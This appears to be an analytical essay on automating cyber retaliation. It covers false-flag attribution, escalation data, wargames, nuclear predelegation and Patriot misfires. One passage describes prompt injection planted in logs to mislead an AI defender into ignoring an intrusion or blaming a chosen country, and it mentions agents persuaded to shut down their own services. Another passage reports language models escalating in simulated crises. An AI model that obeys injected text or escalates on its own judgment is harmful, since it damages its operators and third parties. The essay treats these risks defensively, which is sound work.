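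Formal accusations took 32 months. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) dates the indictment to 15 October 2020. Four days later, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) said that a GRU unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible.

A program with a rule to act on any match above 99 per cent would have attributed the attack to North Korea at once. Such a program may also be easier to deceive than a person, because a forger who obtains a copy of the software can adjust a forgery until it matches, but has to guess what a human investigator will notice.

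### Turla's Iranian tools, 2019

Turla, a hacking group with suspected links to Russia's Federal Security Service, had no need to forge anything because it used other people's tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advisories on Turla's use of two tools, Neuron and Nautilus, in November 2017 and January 2018. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (21 October 2019) revised that account, concluding that the tools were very likely Iranian and that the people behind them almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

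Turla had broken into an Iranian group's systems and copied its lists of victims, its passwords and the code needed to build its tools. It tried the tools on victims it had already hacked by other means, then used them against new ones. It also searched more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian back door and sent its own malware to some victims through Iranian control servers. According to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*, this is believed to be the first publicly known case of one state-backed group hijacking another's attack infrastructure.

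Computer Weekly reports that the investigation took two years. The NCSC and the US National Security Agency had to compare many victims. On some machines, someone using an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed the software, and Turla had connected to it later. Anyone who saw only the installation, or only the tools, would reasonably have blamed Iran.

The NCSC concluded that Turla was pursuing its own intelligence needs, and did not suggest that Turla wanted to get Iran into trouble. But the case shows a weakness in having officials approve a list of a known group's servers and letting software act when an attack comes from one of them. Even if every server on the list belonged to Iranian hackers, a Russian could be controlling them. If the software disabled one, Iran would see an unprovoked attack.

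All three investigations eventually found the right culprits, but they may be weak evidence of how often investigators do. As The Cipher Brief points out, a successful false flag doesn't look like one, so the known cases are the ones that failed.

### How confident should the software be?

A threshold that seems safe in peacetime may be unsafe in a crisis. For example, suppose software finds clues that match one state's usual methods. Before seeing the clues, analysts put the chance that this state is behind a serious attack at 30 per cent, the chance of a mimic (someone deliberately imitating that state) at 5 per cent, and the chance of anyone else at 65 per cent. The clues would appear 90 per cent of the time if that state did it, 80 per cent if a mimic did, and 2 per cent if anyone else did.

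Multiplying each starting estimate by the chance of the clues gives 0.27 for the suspect, 0.04 for the mimic and 0.013 for the rest, a total of 0.323. The suspect's share of that total is 0.27 ÷ 0.323, or about 84 per cent. Now suppose a crisis gives third parties more to gain from a deception, so the mimic's starting estimate rises to 20 per cent and the estimate for the rest falls to 50 per cent.

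| Who did it | Before the clues, peacetime | Before the clues, crisis | After the clues, peacetime | After the clues, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspected state | 30% | 30% | 84% | 61% |
| A mimic | 5% | 20% | 12% | 36% |
| Anyone else | 65% | 50% | 4% | 2% |

If the software's designers used the peacetime estimates and set it to act at 80 per cent confidence, it would also act in the crisis, because the clues are the same. About one response in six would hit the wrong party in peacetime, and nearly two in five would in the crisis.

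More clues of the same kind would barely help. A second, independent clue that the mimic can copy as well as the first raises the crisis figure only from 61 to 65 per cent, because it mostly rules out parties that were already unlikely. A stricter threshold would also be a problem, because even if mimicry were impossible, the original clues would only just reach the 95 per cent that Britain reported for the Olympic attack.

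A crisis may also give the suspect more reason to attack. If it doubled the estimates for both the suspect and the mimic, to 60 and 10 per cent, confidence after the clues would be 86 per cent and the old threshold would still work. The threshold's reliability depends on whether imitation becomes more likely relative to a real attack, and nobody has good figures for that. Small Wars Journal observes that people usually attribute hostile cyber activity during a conflict to the states involved or their sympathisers, while few researchers have asked how often third parties exploit the conflict.

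### Who would want to start somebody else's fight?

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two others into fighting each other, much as a chemical catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed itself. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. None ever did, and Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many considered the idea unworkable, but thinks AI and cyber operations have made it more plausible because a provocateur no longer needs a nuclear weapon.

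States wanted to draw others into conflicts long before cyberattacks existed. In 1791 Catherine the Great told her secretary that she was racking her brains to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs, so that her own hands would be free. A weak state might similarly hope that a powerful ally would attack its enemy. In *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, Schneier (2018) guessed that Russia blamed North Korea to disrupt something between the two Koreas and the United States. The Koreas' athletes had marched together at the opening ceremony, so there was some cooperation to disrupt, but the evidence was classified.

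Smaller groups could also trigger an automated response. *From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson et al., 2025) describes hacktivists, politically motivated hackers, who have openly taken sides in wars since 2022 and have begun to attack industrial equipment. Many of their claims remain unverified or exaggerated. If software counted such a claim as evidence against the government a group supports, a few volunteers, or anyone posing as them, could implicate that government.

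Writing for the Modern War Institute, Johnson also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the third party attacks both states and each thinks the other did it. If both had automated responses that could reach the other, one deception would start two response loops. The exchange would still die out if each reply were smaller than the last, as in the response-gain model, but by then each state would have suffered an attack that really came from the other.

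Besides his invented scenarios, Johnson recounts a real incident from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then dismissed the report as fictitious. Software played no part in the minister's mistake, so keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee protection against even a crude fake, although responding by tweet does leave time for a correction.

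The economist Thomas Schelling considered third-party "mischief" in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), where he argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A provocation works only if leaders feel they must act before they can check it. Schelling therefore wanted nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, because their owner would have a few minutes to find out what had happened. An automated counterstrike removes those minutes. The decision to respond has already been made, so a third party only has to supply the conditions that trigger it.

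### Deceiving an AI defender

An AI agent can weigh evidence that a fixed rule would ignore, but an attacker also has more ways to mislead it. An agent that investigates an intrusion reads logs, emails, file names and web pages, and the intruder may have written some of them. Language models do not reliably distinguish material they should analyse from instructions they should follow. An intruder could therefore plant text in a log to make the agent ignore the intrusion or suspect a particular country, a technique called prompt injection. An attacker could also mislead many companies' defences at once by putting false reports into the shared lists of hostile addresses they use.

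The attackers' letter to the Claude team, which may have helped persuade the agents to shut down their own services, was a mild version of this. For now, the most likely result is self-inflicted damage of this kind. An agent authorized to strike back could do the same damage to whoever the attacker chose to blame. Designers can reduce the risk by separating the agent that reads untrusted material from the one that acts, and by requiring evidence from sensors the intruder could not have altered.

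AI may also make attackers harder to identify. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, warn that "confident attribution" may become impossible because AI either produces attacks that are very hard to trace or floods investigators with disinformation. They contrast this with a nuclear attack, which satellites and forensic analysis could trace. They present the loss of attribution as a possibility and give no data. It is plausible partly because, if many groups have the same models write their code, a programmer's habits will reveal less about who wrote it.

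AI can help investigators too, as it did at Hugging Face. Comparing a Rich header with the program it describes is fairly mechanical, and an agent could probably do it in minutes now that Kaspersky has shown what to look for. But a careful forger could run the same test before releasing the malware. Learning who sent an intruder is also harder than reconstructing what it did. Even OpenAI needed days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

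### Evidence that software may not have

Governments can identify an attacker using informants, intercepted conversations and knowledge of a rival's aims, as well as clues left in malware. The Cipher Brief argues that false flags are often meant to make the public doubt the official account, and so weaken support for a response, rather than to fool intelligence services. The outcome of the Olympic case fits this view. In *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, Demers said the attempt to blame North Korea had failed.

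Evidence of this kind can raise confidence far more than another technical clue. In the crisis example, suppose an informant would have a 50 per cent chance of reporting the suspect's involvement if the suspect were guilty, and a 5 per cent chance if it were not. One such report would raise confidence in the suspect's guilt from 61 to 94 per cent.

An automatic system would probably not have the report in time. An informant may take days to make contact, and Cisco Talos notes that organisations with human or signals intelligence may be the least likely to share it, for fear of revealing how they got it. An agency could send the software only its verdict and keep the evidence secret, but somebody would still have to reach that verdict first. In the Olympic case, the press first reported a verdict about two weeks after the attack. Software that waited that long before striking back would be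 no faster than a person.

Containing an attack, however, seldom requires knowing who is behind it. Administrators at the Winter Olympics isolated the malware and replaced the affected computers while researchers were still arguing over whether the culprit was North Korea, China or Russia. The UK government credits the administrators with preventing worse disruption.

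## Did past restraint depend on leaders having time to think?

After most known cyberattacks between states, the victim's government had days or months to decide what to do, and it usually did little. Software that responds in seconds could end that restraint if it depended on having time to think, but any other reasons for holding back might still apply.

### How states have replied so far

The best-known figures come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, in which Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness record publicly known cyber operations between pairs of rival states. Writing for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016 and checked whether the target responded with a cyber operation within a year.

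| Target's cyber reply within a year | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None known | 183 | 67% |
| Low-level, such as defacing a website | 54 | 20% |
| More serious | 35 | 13% |

When states replied, they tended to match the severity of the original operation and rarely exceeded it. Of the 35 more serious replies, 25 were American counterattacks in response to repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Some targets also responded outside cyberspace, for example with sanctions or indictments.

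Much of the restraint therefore consisted of not retaliating at all. If each operation and each reply had a one-in-three chance of drawing a reply, only about one exchange in 240 would reach a fifth reply. Software programmed to answer every attack it detected would rule out not replying, which was the most common response.

The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, by Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, describes a larger version of the dataset, with 433 incidents up to 2020. Espionage accounts for 61 per cent of them, and attacks that degrade or destroy something account for 10.7 per cent. No incident scores above six on the severity scale, where ten, the highest level, is an attack that directly causes massive loss of life. But the number of incidents at level four more than doubled from the previous version, to 115.

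Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan reach a similar conclusion in *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), a chapter of their book that uses case studies of how the United States dealt with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Washington was more willing to use cyber operations against Iran and North Korea, over which it had a clear advantage, but they judge that none of this activity "could reasonably be characterized as escalatory".

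The public data have serious gaps:

- Governments hide many operations. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis point out in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to conduct covert cyberattacks in 2018. A later Russian or Iranian attack might have been a reprisal, and outside researchers would have no way to know.
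- The dataset leaves out incidents that it attributes to non-state groups. Derbyshire and colleagues describe attacks on three Iranian steel manufacturers in 2022 by Predatory Sparrow, a purportedly pro-Israel group, and an attack the following year that left 180 customers without water for two days. The group behind the second has reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.
- Researchers measure escalation in different ways. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) notes that they often use the number or severity of incidents as a stand-in, which makes their results hard to compare.

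The totals also count a reply after eleven months the same as one after an hour, so they cannot show whether faster replies were harsher, a question that matters especially for automation.

Healey and Jervis also object to looking only for direct replies, because a government may tolerate several intrusions and then expand its cyber forces without retaliating for any one of them. They report that the Pentagon's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while operations that had once seemed risky became routine. In their view, cyber conflict has intensified for decades, even though no cyberattack has yet led a state to respond with military force.

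### Five explanations for restraint

Scholars have offered several explanations, and each makes a different prediction about what happens when software takes over the reply.

| Why states held back | What it predicts under automation |
|---|---|
| Cyber tools are weak and slow to prepare | Restraint lasts until the tools improve |
| Secrecy lets leaders ignore an attack or answer it quietly | Restraint lasts if the software's replies also stay hidden |
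| Rivals tacitly agree on limits | Restraint lasts if both sides' designers build in the same limits |
| People see cyber harm as less serious than physical harm | Exchanges may grow online, but people still hesitate to use force |
| Leaders had time to deliberate | Restraint fails if the reply comes before anyone has considered it |

Only the last explanation fails directly when leaders have less time to think. The others could still fail for different reasons. For instance, a tacit agreement depends on each side recognising the other's limits, and a program may not detect that an opponent has deliberately held back.

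The Lonergans are the main proponents of the first explanation. As Healey and Jervis summarise their argument, a cyber capability may not be ready when a crisis breaks out, its effects are uncertain and often limited, and using it may reveal a weakness that the target can then fix. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett favour the explanation based on tacit agreement, arguing that rivals have settled on rough upper and lower bounds for cyber competition because neither side wants a war.

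The clearest example of restraint that depended on time to think is from June 2019, after Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump cancelled airstrikes at the last minute over concern that killing perhaps 150 people would escalate the conflict. He allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. If the airstrikes had started automatically when the drone was lost, Trump would have had no time to cancel them.

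But the same case supports other explanations. Trump had a non-lethal option and probably chose it because it seemed less provocative. Most cases in the record have this problem. The tools were limited, the operations were at least partly secret and people made the decisions, so researchers cannot tell from the record alone which mattered most. To isolate the effect of deliberation, they would need cases in which leaders had very different amounts of time but similar tools and similar reasons to fight.

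### When a safety valve stops working

Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have usually relieved pressure, because they let leaders respond without killing anyone. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, for example, floods of traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites, a much milder response than a missile strike. But Healey and Jervis expect this to continue only if the coming decades resemble the past few. Great powers avoided any kind of fight with one another after the Cold War, so their restraint online may simply have reflected the wider peace.

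Healey and Jervis describe three ways in which cyber operations could start to add to the pressure. Competition online could become so intense that an attack sparks a wider crisis. A crisis that began for other reasons could tempt states to use cyber weapons they had kept in reserve. If war seemed likely anyway, each side might want to strike before its opponent fixed the weaknesses that the attack relied on. They call this last change an "escalation inversion", because features that make cyber operations attractive as a mild option in peacetime, such as causing no deaths, make an early attack more tempting in a crisis.

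They compare the danger to that of the mobilisation timetables of 1914, when governments feared losing a war by preparing too late. Such fear shortens the time for thought even without software. A leader who has six hours to consider an attack may use only one if the weapon could stop working at any moment.

The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that a surprise cyberattack would gain much, because the victim could still respond with its armed forces while engineers restored power. Healey and Jervis reply that leaders' beliefs are what matter, and that many leaders act as though a first strike would be valuable. This is a reasonable answer for the decision to attack, though a leader who shared Freedman's doubts would be in much less of a hurry.

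The choice of evidence matters here too. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* focuses on a crisis between China and the United States because political caution in calmer times could hide whatever incentives cyber capabilities create. The Institute for Defense Analyses objects to the claim that cyber operations help calm military crises because the studies behind that claim were not designed to test it.

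The war on Iran that began in February 2026 is a recent case of cyber operations during open fighting. Ferren writes in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* (Council on Foreign Relations) that Iranian state-aligned hackers had reportedly compromised American critical infrastructure since the war began. The FBI and the National Security Agency had warned that financial networks might be next. This fits the older pattern in which a weaker state uses cyber operations because it cannot match its enemy's armed forces. The case does not test whether a cyberattack can start a war, because military force came first.

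Ferren mentions no automated reply by either side. The article is about American strategy and dates from early in the war, so the omission is only weak evidence that none occurred. An outsider would also struggle to identify one, since a fast reply could come from software or from an operator who had prepared it in advance.

### What surveys and wargames add

In an experiment, unlike in historical cases, researchers can vary one condition at a time. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested the idea of a firebreak, a psychological gap between cyber and physical attacks that would stop a conflict from spreading from one to the other. They described to Americans attacks that had the same effect, such as the destruction of a power plant, but used different means. Respondents were considerably less willing to retaliate with force if the attack was a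 cyberattack.

Healey and Jervis caution that the firebreak could encourage the first attack even as it discourages retaliation, because an adversary who expects a mild response to a cyberattack has more reason to launch one.

Other surveys suggest that what people know about the attacker may matter more than the means of attack. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that covertness has the largest effect on escalation, because it affects how certain victims are about who attacked them and how long they take to find out. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, surveyed 2,025 Americans and found that support for retaliation fell as attribution became less certain. If doubt helps restrain governments, a program that treats 84 per cent confidence as enough to act on removes that restraint as well as the delay.

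These surveys measure the public's views, and a minister who has secret intelligence and is under pressure from angry generals might choose differently. They also provide little evidence about automated responses within cyberspace, which happen before the public has formed a view.

Wargames offer more direct evidence of how people make these decisions. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes games in which military officers and students played China and the United States in a dispute over the South China Sea. The players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations.

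#### A wargame with 115 teams

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger game for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, with 580 players, including officials, soldiers, academics and students. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, told others that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, and did both or neither for the rest.

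Every team faced a limited crisis first, and most then faced an invasion in which the neighbour was considering a nuclear strike. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9 per cent did in the second:

| Condition | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon only | 21% |
| Had it and were vulnerable to one | 11% |
| Were vulnerable only | 0% |
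| Neither | 0% |

Vulnerability mostly made teams more cautious, although many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to panic and strike first. Overconfidence in the cyber weapon proved more dangerous. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of the teams that had the weapon and were not vulnerable used it, as did 92 per cent of those that had it and were vulnerable. More than 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon still included its use in their plans. Having the weapon also encouraged teams to attack by other means. Of the 43 teams whose written plans included a campaign against the neighbour's nuclear forces, 19 combined the cyber weapon with other kinds of attack.

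Some vulnerable teams feared that a cyberattack would cut them off from their nuclear forces, so they gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch or proposed automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had only hacked the command system. It planned to tell the neighbour about this order to deter it from attacking.

These results are mixed evidence for the idea that deliberation produces restraint. The teams had about three hours for both crises, and some used that time to decide that later decisions should be made without deliberation. But discussion also restrained some players. One said the group had "overruled and impeached" them for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

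Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically effective to see whether even an extreme capability would change behaviour. The teams had no live opponent, so the researchers could not observe whether one side's reply would provoke the other's. They also did not vary how long the teams had to decide. The game is therefore better evidence about why leaders might automate than about what would happen after they did. In a later paper, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that network layout also matters, because an attacker has more to gain from striking central nodes when a network relies on only a few of them.

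#### When the machines are in the game

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame with autonomous weapons for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues. Players chose how much their systems could do without human approval, and used these settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed then led to inadvertent escalation.

This is the most direct experimental support for the worry about speed, but it comes from one exploratory game about conventional forces. It shows that players can plausibly get into this kind of trouble, but not how often real governments would. The signalling is troubling in itself, because a leader who uses autonomy to look tough has a reason not to switch it off when a crisis gets worse.

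#### Language models as leaders

A designer might try to restore some deliberation by having an AI model consider each reply before the software sends it, but early experiments were discouraging. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the governments of eight imaginary countries. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

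Those models are now obsolete. In 2025 a team at CSIS tested seven later models on hundreds of foreign-policy scenarios and found large differences in how readily they recommended escalation. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about each other's intentions, but none chose to give way, and threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions.

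Developers have since released stronger models, and a model may treat an imaginary war as a game to win. None of these experiments tested an agent defending a real network under narrow rules. Still, Payne's results suggest that time spent reasoning does not by itself make a model cautious. A pause may give leaders time to fear for their own country and get advice from people who disagree with them, and faster reasoning would not necessarily provide that fear or advice.

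### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of flash escalation think the focus on the last few seconds is misplaced. ALSSA, a US military centre that publishes guidance on joint operations, says that claiming cyberattacks happen at machine speed is like timing an airstrike from the moment the bomb leaves the aircraft. An offensive cyber operation can last several hours, after weeks, months or years of gathering intelligence and developing tools.

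Suppose an operation takes six months to prepare and an hour to approve. Automating the approval would shorten the whole process by about 0.02 per cent. If both sides had to start from nothing after each attack, their leaders would have months between replies, however fast the software ran.

Scholars who doubt the value of cyber coercion also point out, as War on the Rocks reports, that it is hard to produce a particular effect on a particular target at the right time. Attacks that need little preparation usually do limited damage. Worms are the main exception, but a state that released one could harm its own companies and allies.

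Finally, the sceptics can cite empirical research. Erica Lonergan, writing for the Atlantic Council, observes that most practitioners and academics long assumed cyber operations were dangerously escalatory, but that researchers using wargames, statistics, surveys and case studies have since found little support for this.

States can do much of the work before a crisis begins, which weakens the argument about preparation. Ferren reports that Chinese operators remain embedded in American infrastructure. An attacker who already has access has done the six months of work, so the hour needed for approval may be most of the remaining delay. The need to prepare limits how many replies a state can have ready, but the state could still launch those very quickly.

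### How far has AI shortened the preparation?

The answer depends on the stage of the operation. AI agents can find weaknesses and break in within hours or days, as the 2025 espionage campaign and the attack on Hugging Face showed. For targets like these, the estimate of "months or years" is out of date.

But those attackers wanted access or data. To shut down a particular power station, an attacker also has to learn how its equipment works, build something that will disrupt it and, ideally, test that on similar equipment. If the government cares about bystanders, somebody must also find out who else depends on the station. AI can probably speed up much of this by reading manuals and writing code, but none of the AI-run attacks described so far required an agent to do all of it. Faster software also can't speed up some steps, such as waiting for an engineer to log in.

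Shorter preparation would let a state keep more attacks ready, even if the final attack gets no faster. Suppose one team takes six months to gain access to a target and keeps that access for a year before the target's owner closes it. The team will have access to about two targets at any time. If AI cuts the preparation to a week, the same team could have access to about 52, enough for a long exchange of rapid replies.

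Defenders can also use AI. If they found and closed each opening within a month, the team's stock would fall from 52 to about four. The AI systems in DARPA's second contest took an average of 45 minutes to repair a flaw, but power stations and other industrial sites often wait much longer to install repairs because they cannot easily shut down. The balance between preparation and repair may therefore vary greatly between targets, and it could favour the attacker at the sites where an attack would do the most physical harm.

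If it does, both the first and the last of the five explanations will weaken. The slowness of cyber tools would no longer hold states back, and governments would depend more on deliberation for restraint while handing some of it to software.

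## Does delegating in advance cost leaders time or buy it?

Critics of delegating in advance argue that it takes time away from leaders, because it moves the decision from the crisis to an earlier date, when nobody knows who will attack, why, or what else will be going on. Supporters argue that it gives leaders more time, because if software contains an attack within seconds, the damage stops growing and leaders can take a day to decide whether to retaliate.

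Delegating in advance can give leaders time or take it away, depending on which action they delegate. Suppose an intruder is ten minutes from shutting down a power grid, and the government needs six hours to identify the intruder. Software that cuts the intruder off gives the government those six hours, while software that strikes back at the apparent source acts before the government knows who is responsible, and may not save the grid. Governments have delegated both defence and retaliation before, with far deadlier weapons.

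### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

President Eisenhower first authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in defence against an air attack on the United States. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a White House analysis, dates this authorisation to 18 April 1956. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Eisenhower approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the heads of the Strategic Air Command and the US commands for Europe and the Atlantic. He feared that a surprise attack on Washington would kill the president or cut him off before he could order a response.

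The conditions depended on what a commander wanted to do:

- Commanders could act without consulting the president against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to launch missiles at the United States. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, confirmed this to President Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).
- Before any other use they had to "make every effort" to reach the president or a successor, so far as the survival of their command allowed.
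- If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad, commanders could use nuclear weapons against those forces. They could not strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.
- The authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president again.

Eisenhower thus gave commanders the most freedom when they were stopping an attack. He considered using nuclear weapons on military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter", according to the National Security Archive. He also worked hard on the wording of the instructions. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, an adviser acknowledged that one draft would have let commanders attack any Soviet or Chinese forces without restriction. Burr (2001) adds in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that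 only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and that the final version covered only major attacks, to keep a border clash from turning nuclear.

Delegating the power to retaliate took almost no time away from a president who was alive and reachable. It may even have added time, because a president who knows that retaliation will follow the destruction of Washington has less reason to order it on an unconfirmed warning.

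Eisenhower insisted that a commander should know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred. But the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* allowed a commander who had tried every means of communication and failed to assume that an attack on the United States had occurred. This made the trigger a weaker point, because a technical failure could also cut off communication.

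### Why later officials were uneasy

In January 1961 Bundy warned President Kennedy about "decisions-in-advance" that might let a subordinate "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force, and they still applied during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He had come to think pre-delegation was "not in the US interest", yet the following year he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions. Johnson understood it to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

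*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr 2012) describes a more specific problem that Johnson's advisers brought him in October 1968. If an attack on the United States killed the president or left him missing, the standing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which country was responsible. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser. Johnson changed the orders the next day so that commanders could limit the response to the country responsible and had to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

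The critics' best historical evidence is the emergency orders for nuclear war. The main war plan had let a president spare China since the early 1960s, but nobody had updated the emergency orders to match. The old orders fixed the response in advance, so commanders could not take account of who had attacked. Software with a fixed response has the same fault, since it cannot adjust to the attacker either.

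No attack ever met the conditions, so the fact that no commander misused the authority says little about how safe it was.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system resembles automated cyber response more closely. Its software identifies targets and, in automatic mode, fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people in total, and Scharre used these incidents as a warning.

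On the night of 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado on its way back from Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without the crew knowing. The Patriot computer used very broad criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider picture of nearby aircraft.

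The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But a rule of waiting would have served them badly if a real missile had been heading for their radar.

Commanders responded by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. This check failed in April, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades. He says that radio interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired by itself. With no ballistic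 missile to hit, its missile struck a US Navy F/A-18. The official inquiry instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to Ricks (2004) in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

The same automation also worked against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused any damage. But the board criticized the largely automatic procedure, which suited heavy missile attacks, as a poor match for a war with about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there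 was much less that it could misidentify. The designers had therefore made their decision in advance for conditions unlike those Patriot faced in this war.

After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the air force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to get that approval. Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that luckily no more missiles came.

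### Can a person with seconds to object control the machine?

Hawley blames the shootings partly on excessive trust. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite good reason to doubt it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

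*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a larger test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct.

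People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. If the suggestions contradicted them in about half the rounds, as random ones would, they gave way in up to 46 per cent of the disagreements. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended somewhat on how much people knew about the technology:

| Background in AI | Estimated chance of changing the answer |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling (the peak) | 25% |
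| Highest | 16% |

People with a little knowledge thus deferred the most. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, and the experiment's participants had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without a time limit, hardly better than guessing. They were also members of the public with nothing at stake. The experiment is better evidence about who listens to AI than about how often a trained operator would let a bad decision through.

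People do sometimes overrule machines. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. But Petrov had to judge a warning and pass it on, not cancel a launch that would otherwise go ahead by itself.

A supervisor who has no time to learn anything new can only follow a habit. If that habit is to let actions proceed, the power to object makes no difference, and if it is to stop everything, the automation is useless. To have real control, the supervisor needs enough time to check something the machine has not already taken into account. The crew that fired on the Tornado, for example, might have called somebody with a fuller picture of the airspace. A minute could have been enough for that if they had had working communications and different training.

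Staying alert is also difficult. The general in charge of the army's air-defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that training, design and procedures can reduce the bias. The army started teaching Patriot crews to question the system's identifications, but when Hawley wrote, 14 years after the shootings, crews were still making similar mistakes in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

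### Why both sides might delegate anyway

Two governments can each want people to control retaliation and still hand it to software. Suppose A and B must each choose whether their cyber counterattacks need human approval, without knowing what the other has chosen. The scores below are invented, and higher is better:

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets *x* |
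| A delegates | A gets *x*, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each side would rather both keep human approval than both delegate, and does worst when it alone keeps approval. The outcome depends on *x*, the score a side gets when it alone delegates.

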